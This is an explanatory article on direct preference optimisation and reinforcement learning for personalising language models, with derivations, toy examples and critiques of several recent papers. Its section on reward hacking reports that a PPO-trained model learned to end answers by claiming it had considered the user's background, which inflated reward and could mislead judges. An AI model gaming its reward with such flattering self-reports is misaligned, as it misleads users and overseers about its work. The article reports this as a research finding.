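# Direct Preference Optimisation and Reinforcement Learning for Personalised Language Models

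## How DPO and reinforcement learning learn from preferences

Developers first train a language model to predict the text in a very large corpus. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it to imitate examples of good answers. Most developers then add a stage of training on comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write answers of that kind.

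There are two main ways to train a language model on people's comparisons of answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older one, uses the comparisons to build a scoring model, then has the language model write new answers and reinforces those that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a scoring model or new answers. Both usually rest on the assumption that people broadly agree about which answer is better, and personalisation addresses cases where they don't.

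The question "How do vaccines work?" can be answered correctly in brief or in detail. The short answer says that a vaccine gives the immune system a harmless piece of a germ to practise on, so that it responds faster to the real thing. The detailed answer spends five paragraphs on antigens, B cells, T cells and immune memory. Ana, a nursing student revising for an exam, prefers the detailed answer, while Ben, a parent in a clinic waiting room, prefers the short one. Neither is wrong, and their preferences depend on the situation as well as the person, since Ana might want the short answer on the bus home. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about experts and beginners, and about one person at different moments.

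The context, written $c$, is whatever makes the better answer differ in this way. The question is $x$ and an answer is $y$. A preference pair is two answers to one question, one marked as preferred ($y_w$) and the other as rejected ($y_l$). Ana and Ben supply a flipped pair, meaning that they rank the same two answers to the same question in opposite orders.

### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison gives an order and no measure of how much better the winner is. To get from one to the other, both methods normally assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, the reward $r$, and makes the chance of one answer beating another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

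$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, c) = \sigma\big(r(x,c,y_1) - r(x,c,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a reward difference of zero into a 50% chance and a large positive difference into near certainty. If the detailed answer is worth 1 to Ana and the short one 0, she picks the detailed answer $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, of the time. If Ben's rewards are the reverse, he picks the detailed answer 27% of the time.

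In RLHF, a separate network, the reward model $r_\phi$, learns these scores. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises $-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,c,y_w) - r_\phi(x,c,y_l)\big)$ over the preference pairs. This loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one.

Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so adding ten points to every answer in Ana's context changes none of her choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. When the reward also takes the user's context into account, that amount can depend on the user too. The pairs can therefore show which answer Ana prefers and how reliably, but not whether she is better served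 than Ben.

Bradley-Terry also assumes more than a consistent order of preference. If somebody prefers answer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, the reward differences add up, so the formula requires them to prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 73% of the time, their order of preference is still consistent, but no Bradley-Terry reward fits those percentages. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the general condition in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*: the log-odds of the preferences must sum to zero around every triangle of answers. When they don't, using a larger network does not remove the error.

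### The objective that both methods share

The language model in training is called the policy, $\pi$, because it is a rule for choosing answers: a probability distribution over $y$ given the question and the context. Simply maximising its reward would be risky. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers in its training data, and a policy free to wander will find odd text that happens to score well. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for drifting away from a frozen starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the SFT model:

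$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,c)}\big[r(x,c,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x,c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,c)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward of the answers that the policy writes. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those answers. It is zero when $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical and grows as they move apart. $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Training averages the whole expression over questions and contexts.

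A toy example shows the trade-off between reward and penalty. Suppose the two vaccine answers are the only ones possible, the reference model writes the detailed answer 20% of the time whoever is asking, and $\beta$ is 0.5. In Ana's context, a policy identical to the reference model scores 0.20. A policy that always writes the detailed answer gets the full reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of 0.80, so it scores slightly worse than the reference model. The best policy writes the detailed answer 65% of the time and scores 0.41.

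### Deriving the DPO loss

That 65% comes from the formula that DPO is derived from. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, part of a course on RLHF, sets out every line of the algebra, but there are only a few main steps.

Begin by writing the KL divergence as an average over the policy's answers, then flip the sign and divide by $\beta$. Maximising the objective is the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c)\,e^{\,r(x,c,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

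This is nearly a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. It falls short because the denominator does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing the denominator by its own sum, the normaliser $Z(x,c)$, repairs this and only adds a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions coincide, so the optimal policy is

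$$\pi^*(y\mid x,c) = \frac{1}{Z(x,c)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,c,y)\Big)$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For Ana, the detailed answer gets a weight of $0.2 \times e^{2} = 1.48$ and the short one gets $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$, so the detailed answer's probability is 1.48 out of 2.28, or 65%. For Ben, the factor $e^{2}$ applies to the short answer instead and the detailed answer's probability drops to 3%, so the same reference model yields very different optimal policies in the two contexts.

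With two answers the sum is trivial. With every possible text it is hopeless, because $Z$ runs over all of them. The step that made DPO possible is to solve the equation for the reward instead of the policy:

$$r(x,c,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c)} + \beta \log Z(x,c)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair share the question and the context, so both carry the same term $\beta \log Z(x,c)$, and it cancels. (It would not cancel if one answer came from Ana's context and the other from Ben's.) What remains is a probability of preference in terms of the policy alone. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, ask for the observed preferences to be as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

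$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x,c)}\right)\right]$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, with the implicit reward $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of $r_\phi$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every Bradley-Terry reward has an equivalent of this form, so the substitution loses no generality.

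Suppose that partway through training, the policy writes the detailed answer 40% of the time in Ana's context, up from 20%, and the short one 60%, down from 80%. The implicit rewards are $0.5 \times \ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.35$ and $0.5 \times \ln(0.6/0.8) = -0.14$. Their difference is 0.49, $\sigma(0.49)$ is 0.62, and the loss on a pair in which Ana chose the detailed answer is $-\ln 0.62 = 0.48$. At the start of training, when the policy and reference model were identical, the loss was 0.69. If Ben had supplied the pair and chosen the short answer, and the policy gave the same probabilities in his context, the loss would be 0.97.

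The loss already counts Ana's pair as correctly ordered, although the policy still writes the short answer more often than the detailed one. Wills and colleagues stress that DPO compares ratios to the reference model, and that the answer with the better ratio is not necessarily more probable than the other answer or a better text.

The other feature is where training stops. The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Its weight shrinks as the preferred answer's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected one's, from 0.5 at the start of Ana's training to 0.38 at the point above. If the data contain many choices by Ana, 73% of them for the detailed answer, the updates from her opposing choices cancel out when the implicit rewards differ by exactly 1, which gives the 65% policy again. If the data contain only one label for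 this pair, nothing in the loss itself offsets the updates, and the gap between the implicit rewards can keep growing.

### Sampling, scoring and reinforcing

Reinforcement learning approaches the same optimum by trial and error. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes the answer more or less probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. This training is on-policy because the answers come from the current model. Plain DPO is offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand.

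The raw score is a poor guide to the update, since an answer worth 0.6 is good news on a hard question and bad news on an easy one. Reinforcement learning uses the advantage instead, the amount by which an answer beats expectations. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm most closely associated with RLHF, a further network called the critic or value model learns what to expect. PPO also limits each step. With $q$ for the ratio between the new and the old probability of what the policy wrote, and $A$ for the advantage, it maximises

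$$\min\big(q\,A,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(q,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a good answer had a probability of 20% when the policy generated it, raising that probability above 24% does not increase the objective any further. Real systems usually apply this limit to each token, which is a word or part of a word. They commonly subtract the KL penalty from the reward.

According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the critic requires substantial extra computing and memory on top of the policy, the reference model and the reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the critic. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average score replaces the critic's estimate of the expected score. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that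 the critic is typically as large as the policy. However, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often needs many more samples per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the other answers in its group. The standard version also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss.

Suppose the policy, still identical to the reference model, writes four answers to Ana, one detailed and three short. A reward model given her context scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the detailed answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each short one −0.58. The same four answers written for Ben score 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the sign of every advantage reverses. In reinforcement learning, context therefore enters through both the policy's prompt and the reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, so context enters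 through the prompt and the preference label.

### What the DPO variants change

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the DPO loss that keep its main advantage, training directly on labelled answers. Five of them appear repeatedly in the literature on personalisation.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared error around a fixed target, which stops the gap between the two answers from growing without limit. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that DPO, without a separate reward model, loses a source of regularisation and may settle on a single answer, which IPO is meant to prevent. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that IPO still solves the shared objective, but its reward is the probability that an answer is preferred to one drawn from the reference model. *Margin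 Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for using the same target for every pair, however strong or weak the preference.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on single answers labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. It compares each answer with a reference point that changes during training.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO; Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) drops the reference model. It combines the ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss with a penalty on the rejected answer, so imitation and preference training happen in one stage.

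Simple preference optimisation (SimPO; Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) uses the average log-probability per token as its reward and requires the preferred answer to score higher than the rejected one by a minimum margin. The aim is to train on the quantity that governs what the model writes. Meng, Xia and Chen found that after ordinary DPO, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

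*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) introduces CPO, a method designed for machine translation. CPO replaces DPO's reference model with a uniform distribution and adds an SFT term on the preferred answer.

In the table, $\ell(y)$ is $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)$, $\bar\ell(y)$ is $\ell(y)$ divided by the answer's length in tokens, and $\rho(y)$ is $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c)\big)$.

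| Method | Loss on one example | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w)-\beta\rho(y_l)\big)$ | yes |
| IPO | $\big(\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | yes |
| KTO | good: $\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(\rho(y)-z_0))\big]$; bad: $\lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-\rho(y)))\big]$ | yes |
| ORPO | $-\bar\ell(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{o(y_w)}{o(y_l)}\Big)$, with $o(y)=\frac{e^{\bar\ell(y)}}{1-e^{\bar\ell(y)}}$ | no |
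| SimPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\bar\ell(y_w)-\beta\bar\ell(y_l)-\gamma\big)$ | no |
| CPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\ell(y_w)-\beta\ell(y_l)\big)-\ell(y_w)$ | no |

Every row uses context in the same way, by conditioning the answer's probability on it. None of the changes was designed to handle disagreement between users, and KTO's may even mix users together. In principle, its reference point $z_0$ is a KL divergence for each prompt, but Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate one value for each small batch of examples, and a batch may well include both Ana and Ben.

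The variants also differ in how much tuning they need. In *SimPER*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) count one adjustable setting in DPO and IPO, two in SimPO and CPO, and three in KTO, and describe results as highly sensitive to these settings. A comparison that tunes one method and leaves another at its defaults is therefore weak evidence about the losses.

### Context that is stated, inferred or hidden

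The formulas above require $c$, which is often unavailable. Personalisation differs considerably across three cases.

In the simplest case, the prompt includes the context explicitly, either as Ana's profile or as her own instruction ("I'm a nursing student, give me the mechanism"), and the policy is $\pi(y\mid x,c)$ as written. The derivation needs no change, since it holds for each prompt separately and a question with a profile attached is only a longer prompt.

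The system may instead infer the context from a record $H$ of Ana's past choices. Its estimate $\hat c$ may be a written persona or a list of numbers, and the policy becomes $\pi(y\mid x,\hat c(H))$. Xie and colleagues describe methods of both kinds. An error in $\hat c$ affects the answer regardless of which loss trained the policy. Because the record is usually short, some systems pool users with similar tastes into groups.

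Often, though, the context is hidden: it shaped the labels, and nobody recorded it. Information about the user is missing from standard RLHF data, as Xie and colleagues note. The policy is then only $\pi(y\mid x)$, and if every user judges the same pairs, the preferences it can learn from are an average:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \sum_c p(c\mid x)\,\sigma\big(r(x,c,y_1)-r(x,c,y_2)\big)$$

If half of the people who ask about vaccines are like Ana and half are like Ben, the detailed answer wins $(73\% + 27\%)/2 = 50\%$ of its comparisons. The optimal difference in implicit reward is then zero, so a perfectly trained DPO policy still writes the detailed answer 20% of the time, the same as before training. A reward model trained on the same labels gives the two answers equal scores, so both have zero advantage in GRPO, and PPO cannot increase the reward by favouring either one. Neither method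 can produce Ana's 65% or Ben's 3%. If one group is larger, the average shifts towards its preference, a tendency that Liu and colleagues describe in conventional DPO.

### Why the two methods ought to agree

Suppose both methods have Ana's and Ben's contexts in the prompt, rewards that follow Bradley-Terry, ample comparisons of all the relevant answers, and a policy flexible enough to represent any distribution. A reward model fitted to those comparisons recovers each user's rewards up to a constant, and reinforcement learning that reaches its optimum produces a policy that writes the detailed answer 65% of the time for Ana and 3% for Ben. DPO at the minimum of its loss produces the same policy. The two methods agree in each context separately, so they still agree when more users are added. This result does not extend to IPO, which solves the objective for a different reward, or to losses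 without a reference model, which omit the penalty that defines the objective. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) dispute the result even under these conditions, arguing in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* that the distribution DPO aims at is not the one in the original derivation.

Yet the methods give different results in practice, and neither is always better. When Rafailov and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO learned from the true reward function. Lambert, looking at the models of 2025, judges that DPO can produce a good model but not the best one.

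If DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum, a gap between their results must have another cause. An assumption may have failed, perhaps because the preferences do not fit Bradley-Terry or the network cannot represent the optimal policy. The methods may have used different information, for example if a reward model receives a user profile that the DPO prompt lacks, or scores new answers that no preference pair contains. Or one method may not have reached its optimum. This is the most likely explanation for the film-review result, since PPO was given the true reward and had everything else it needed. If reinforcement learning serves Ana and Ben better than DPO, that is evidence against the DPO loss itself only if the comparison has ruled out a difference in information.

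## The case that reinforcement learning personalises better

Advocates of reinforcement learning for personalisation argue that a fixed set of preference pairs stops being useful too early. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) make this case most directly in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that SFT and DPO models soon learn whatever the labels contain, but still personalise mainly by repeating the user's details, inserting keywords or filling in templates.

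Suppose Ana prefers the detailed answer in every pair, and a DPO model starts opening its answers with "As a nursing student, you will appreciate that..." and then gives the same answer it would give anyone. If no rejected answer in the data has that habit, the loss does not directly discourage it. In reinforcement learning, a good reward model would give lower scores to the model's own answers as soon as they showed the habit, and could then penalise the next mistake in the same way.

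*Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to conversations. An assistant often knows nothing about a new user, and what it learns depends partly on its own replies. In a fixed dataset, the earlier turns are already written, so the model never trains on a conversation shaped by its own replies. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that reinforcement learning lets a model explore many possible outputs and optimise the preference reward directly.

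Direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning share an optimum under ideal conditions, so the claim that reinforcement learning personalises better is about real training. In real training, the model learns from a limited set of answers, and the two methods get these answers from different sources.

### Answering from a written profile

Zhu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, to answer questions with a user profile in the prompt. They collected 20,000 questions, had five other language models answer them, and asked GPT-4o to score each answer from 1 to 5. They kept only pairs of answers whose scores differed by more than 2 points. For SFT, they trained the model to imitate the better answer in each pair, and for DPO they used both answers. For PPO, they started from the SFT model and used a Bradley-Terry reward model.

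In a first experiment with about 18,000 samples, SFT and DPO made three passes over the data, while PPO made two and generated about 32,000 answers. Performance soon levelled off under SFT and DPO but kept improving under PPO.

One possible reason for the plateau is that DPO gives each pair less weight as the gap between its implicit rewards grows, with the weight down to 0.05 at a gap of 3. Answers more than two points apart on a five-point scale should be easy to separate, so DPO may soon get little from them. Pairs closer in quality might have stayed useful for longer, but Zhu and colleagues did not try them.

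For the main test, they drew 100 items from each of the easy, medium and hard tiers of PersonaFeedback, a benchmark of questions with user personas. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with GPT-4o's answer to the same question. They chose GPT-4.1 as the judge because it agreed with three human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The win rate is length-controlled, meaning that a regression estimates how much an answer's length swayed the judge and removes that effect. They also tested the models on AlpacaEval, a general benchmark to which they added personas, and on PersonaMem, which has its own personas.

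| Training | 7B: PersonaFeedback | 7B: AlpacaEval | 7B: PersonaMem | 14B: PersonaFeedback | 14B: AlpacaEval | 14B: PersonaMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2 | 31.0 | 20.2 | 34.0 | 44.1 | 23.1 |
| SFT | 38.5 | 35.0 | 26.2 | 43.5 | 47.6 | 31.4 |
| DPO | 37.6 | 34.2 | 30.6 | 42.3 | 48.5 | 30.8 |
| PPO | 53.1 | 40.6 | 33.6 | 61.6 or 65.2 | 53.8 | 44.6 |
| Critique-Post-Edit | 64.1 | 54.5 | 50.2 | 76.8 | 64.0 | 67.1 |

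For the 14B model under PPO, the paper reports 61.6 in its table of results but 65.2 in its text. The second figure is probably right, because the table's scores for the three tiers of general questions average 64.9, not the 57.8 printed there, and correcting that average brings the total to 65.2.

PPO beat DPO by a wide margin on PersonaFeedback. With 300 items, the standard error of a win rate is at most about three points, so PPO's 15.5-point lead with the 7B model is unlikely to be due to chance. DPO's 0.9-point deficit against SFT could easily be noise.

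PPO's lead is smaller on other tests. With the 7B model, it is 6.4 points on AlpacaEval and 3.0 on PersonaMem, and with the 14B model, it is 5.3 and 13.8. Zhu and colleagues wrote their training questions using PersonaFeedback's method, so the largest gap is on the test most like the training data. This is some reason to doubt that all 15.5 points would carry over to a different product or group of users.

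### Reward hacking in personalised training

Some of PPO's improvement came from reward hacking rather than real personalisation. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. Under PPO, the model learned to end an answer by briefly stating that it had taken the user's background and preferences into account. This statement raised the reward considerably but did little to improve the answer.

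In one example, a user asks for a hotel restaurant with a tech atmosphere and light meals during a robotics exhibition in Shanghai. The answer includes a greeting by name, her job title and the fact that she drives a Tesla, and it compares the restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of servo motors. It ends with a note about how thoroughly it has considered her needs. Zhu and colleagues attribute this kind of superficial personalisation to SFT and DPO, but in this example reinforcement learning rewarded it.

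The first part of their remedy was to replace the Bradley-Terry reward model with a generative reward model, which writes a critique of the answer before scoring it. It scores helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness from −5 to +5 each, and the reward is a weighted average that gives personalisation 40%. They trained this model on about 22,000 examples, in which GPT-4o-mini critiqued and scored the answers in their preference pairs.

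The second part gives the method its name, Critique-Post-Edit. The policy writes several answers, and the reward model scores and critiques each one. The policy then uses the critiques to revise its answers, and the reward model scores the revisions. Training uses all the original answers and a random half of the revisions. The policy has the critique in its prompt when it writes a revision, so it might have been unlikely to write the same text from the question alone. The loss therefore compares the revision's probability under the current policy with its probability when it was written.

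An ablation with the 7B model separates the two parts, using six answers per prompt in every run:

| Reward model | Revisions | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | no | 51.8 | 995 |
| Generative | no | 59.5 | 409 |
| Generative | yes | 64.1 | 447 |

The generative reward model more than halved the length of the answers and accounted for most of the gain. Yet the two kinds of reward model had looked similar before training began. The 14B generative model picked the better of two existing PersonaFeedback answers 80.6% of the time, and its Bradley-Terry counterpart did so 78.7% of the time. This test could not reveal the weakness, because the policy exploited it by writing answers that the test did not contain.

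Choosing the revisions at random also worked better than choosing the best ones. When Zhu and colleagues kept the half with the highest rewards, the win rate dropped to 57.0. They suggest that poor answers are valuable in training too. This fits the argument that reinforcement learning improves a model by penalising its own mistakes.

Reward hacking, however, complicates the comparison with DPO. Zhu and colleagues write that superficial cues could mislead even the judge model. Controlling for length removes the advantage of a long answer but not the advantage of a flattering note at the end, so PPO's score of 53.1 may be somewhat inflated. Critique-Post-Edit's score of 64.1 is less prone to such inflation, but its reward model was trained on written critiques, which DPO did not use.

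### Learning about a user during a conversation

Zhu and colleagues trained a model that reads a finished profile. Zhao and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the model must work out who the user is while talking to them. Their method, Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Alignment (RLPA), needs no written example answers. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a hidden profile that includes details such as age, occupation, interests and personality. The simulated user opens with "Hello" and reveals the profile gradually. At each turn, the model in training first writes down the profile it has inferred so far and then replies.

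The model earns two rewards per turn, and PPO maximises their sum. The profile reward measures the overlap between the inferred profile $\hat P$ and the true profile $P$:

$$R^{\text{profile}} = \frac{2\,|\hat P \cap P|}{|\hat P| + |P|}$$

If the true profile has ten items and the model lists four, three of them correct, the reward is $2 \times 3/(4+10) = 0.43$. Wrong guesses lower the reward by making $\hat P$ larger, and missing items lower it by making the overlap smaller. GPT-4o-mini judges the reply and sets the response reward to 1 if the reply is natural, relevant to the user, logical, engaging and informative, and to 0 otherwise.

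Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 3,821 profiles from ALOE, a benchmark for personalised conversation, and compared RLPA with DPO and SFT versions of the same model. The main test used 74 new users whose profiles had the same format as those in training. A second test, Extended, used profiles with kinds of attributes absent from the training profiles. GPT-4o judged every reply over ten turns.

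| Method | Standard test | Extended test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.97 | 1.78 |
| SFT | 44.32 | 24.38 |
| DPO | 45.27 | 27.26 |
| RLPA | 73.38 | 52.74 |

DPO's reported score of 45.27 on the standard test seems to be a mistake. The paper's turn-by-turn scores for DPO average 49.9, which would cut RLPA's lead from 28 points to about 23.5. On the Extended test, the reported averages match the turn-by-turn scores.

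The turn-by-turn results show where that lead comes from:

| Turn | Standard test: DPO | Standard test: RLPA | Extended test: DPO | Extended test: RLPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.76 | 62.16 | 1.37 | 49.32 |
| 2 | 14.86 | 68.92 | 4.11 | 45.21 |
| 5 | 70.27 | 72.97 | 53.42 | 52.05 |
| 10 | 52.70 | 79.73 | 23.29 | 67.12 |

RLPA leads DPO by 55 points on the standard test at the first turn, even though the user has only said "Hello" and there is nothing to personalise to. The first two turns account for nearly half of RLPA's total advantage on that test. By turn 5 the two methods are almost level on the standard test, and DPO is slightly ahead on the Extended test.

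The early lead probably reflects conversational style. GPT-4o judges the replies by playing a user of Weibo, the Chinese social network, who has just accepted a stranger's friend request and is deciding whether to keep chatting. In one of the worked examples in its prompt, a food blogger mentions a failed soufflé and receives a clear, organised list of likely causes, which scores 0 because it reads like an article. Even a capable model does badly at first if it has not learned this standard. GPT-4o itself, prompted to criticise and revise its own replies, scored 13.5 at turn 1 and 85.1 at turn 3.

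The later turns are better evidence for reinforcement learning. DPO's score falls after turn 6 while RLPA's keeps rising, even though both models continue to gain information about the user. Zhao and colleagues also ran a test in which the user's profile changed at turn 6. DPO's score dropped from 71.6 to 25.7 and recovered little, while RLPA scored 70.3 at that turn and reached 82.4 by turn 9. RLPA's result is what one would expect from a model that has practised revising its picture of the user.

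The gain does not depend entirely on access to the true profiles in training. The model still averaged 66.2 when trained with only the response reward, well above DPO. With only the profile reward it averaged 45.5, so learning to describe a user did not by itself teach the model to tailor its responses to that user.

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to look up what it needs to know about a user. *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (Amirizaniani, Salemi and Zamani, 2026) used GRPO to train models to decide when to search a user's past questions and what to search for. GRPO can compare whole sequences of searches and reasoning by their results, whereas a preference between two final answers gives little information about which searches were useful. The paper's 7B model scored 0.526 on a benchmark of personal questions, compared with 0.469 for the best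 competing method and 0.378 without personalisation.

Much of the improvement came from one addition to the advantage. Amirizaniani and colleagues also generated an answer without access to the user's history and subtracted its reward, so that the model was rewarded for personalising only when this improved the answer. Without this step the score was 0.474, barely above the best competitor. The result shows that reinforcement learning can teach this behaviour, but they did not compare their method with DPO, so DPO might be able to teach it too.

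### Separate baselines for separate groups

Wang and colleagues, a team at Apple, raise a problem within reinforcement learning itself. GRPO judges each answer against the average of its group, and they argue that this favours majority tastes. Their alternative, Personalized GRPO (P-GRPO), sorts users into clusters with similar preferences and keeps a running mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of all the rewards each cluster has earned so far. The advantage of an answer with reward $R$ becomes

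$$\tilde A = \frac{R - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers for Ana that earn rewards of 0.28, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34. GRPO uses this group's own mean, 0.31, and its own standard deviation, 0.022. If Ana's cluster has a historical mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, P-GRPO gives quite different advantages:

| Reward | GRPO advantage | P-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
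| 0.28 | −1.34 | −0.2 |
| 0.30 | −0.45 | 0.0 |
| 0.32 | +0.45 | +0.2 |
| 0.34 | +1.34 | +0.4 |

The order of the answers is the same. P-GRPO moves the zero point, because this group did slightly better than the cluster usually does, and it shrinks the advantages, because the four answers differ less than answers in the cluster usually do. Moving the zero point doesn't change the average update, because subtracting the same number from every reward for a prompt affects only the noise. The change of scale matters more, because GRPO stretches even trivial differences within a group to full size, while P-GRPO keeps them small.

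The paper illustrates its claim about majorities with a large group of users whose rewards average 0.8 and a small group whose rewards average 0.3. But in the paper's own equations and algorithm, each GRPO group consists of answers to one prompt for one user. An answer for a minority user is therefore compared only with other answers for that user, whose rewards also average about 0.3. If GRPO instead used an average shared by all users, nearly every answer for the small group would fall below it.

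The appendix offers a second argument, in which each answer either passes or fails. If answers for a group of users pass with probability $\rho$, the average size of the GRPO advantage is $2\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. That is 1.0 when half the answers pass and 0.6 when either 90% or 10% do, so users with moderate pass rates have more influence on training. This effect is real, but it is unrelated to being in a minority, and P-GRPO does not correct it. A cluster with pass rate $\rho$ has mean $\rho$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, so P-GRPO's formula gives the same result.

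A majority can still dominate simply by supplying most of the training prompts. If 90% of them come from people like Ben, most updates to the shared network will move it towards his tastes. The same is true of P-GRPO and DPO.

P-GRPO did help on average in the experiments. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy at predicting which film a user would watch next from 71.9% to 75.7%. Assigning users to clusters at random removed nearly all of this gain, leaving accuracy at 72.0%, so the original clusters evidently carried useful information. Elsewhere the paper gives 63.8% and 65.8% for the four-choice version of this test, without explaining the discrepancy.

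The evidence that P-GRPO treats groups more equally is much weaker. The gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served clusters was 12.5 percentage points under GRPO and 11.3 under P-GRPO with ten clusters. P-GRPO's gap was 10.1 points with a single cluster for everybody and 18.4 with random clusters. Wang and colleagues describe both of these runs as equivalent to one global baseline, so the 8-point difference between them roughly indicates the noise in the measure, and the 1.2-point improvement over GRPO is well within it. With 20 clusters the gap shrank to 6.9 points, but with 50 it grew to 26.9, which they attribute to having too few examples per cluster.

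Wang and colleagues call accounting for these differences in reward "essential" in the abstract on Apple's website, but the full paper's abstract says it "can be helpful", which is the wording the results support.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, apply the idea to individuals rather than groups. They train agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) with separate rewards for doing the task well and for suiting the user. The second reward has a separate baseline for each user, built from that user's past rewards. Their theoretical case against GRPO again assumes a baseline pooled across users, so it applies only when a GRPO group mixes different users.

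In Zhang and colleagues' ablation, replacing the whole optimisation method with GRPO lowered the judge's score from 0.771 to 0.723. Removing the agent's memory of users and useful skills lowered it more, to 0.701. In this system, the information available to the agent mattered at least as much as the algorithm. They did not test DPO, so their results can show only that some forms of reinforcement learning personalise better than others.

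### How GDPO compares with GRPO

Wang and colleagues compared GRPO and P-GRPO with an offline method, group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO), a variant of DPO that conditions training on groups of people. They used three writing tasks. In the first, the model writes music reviews in the style of seven invented personas. In the second, it writes book reviews using data from the review site Goodreads. In the third, it uses the KGRec dataset to describe the next track a listener will choose.

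They measured each text against a reference with three versions of ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, and with cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. Across three tasks, two models and four measures, ordinary GRPO scored higher than GDPO in 22 of 24 comparisons. GDPO scored higher only in cosine similarity on KGRec, by 0.318 to 0.291 with Qwen3-8B and by 0.309 to 0.307 with Google's smaller Gemma-2B.

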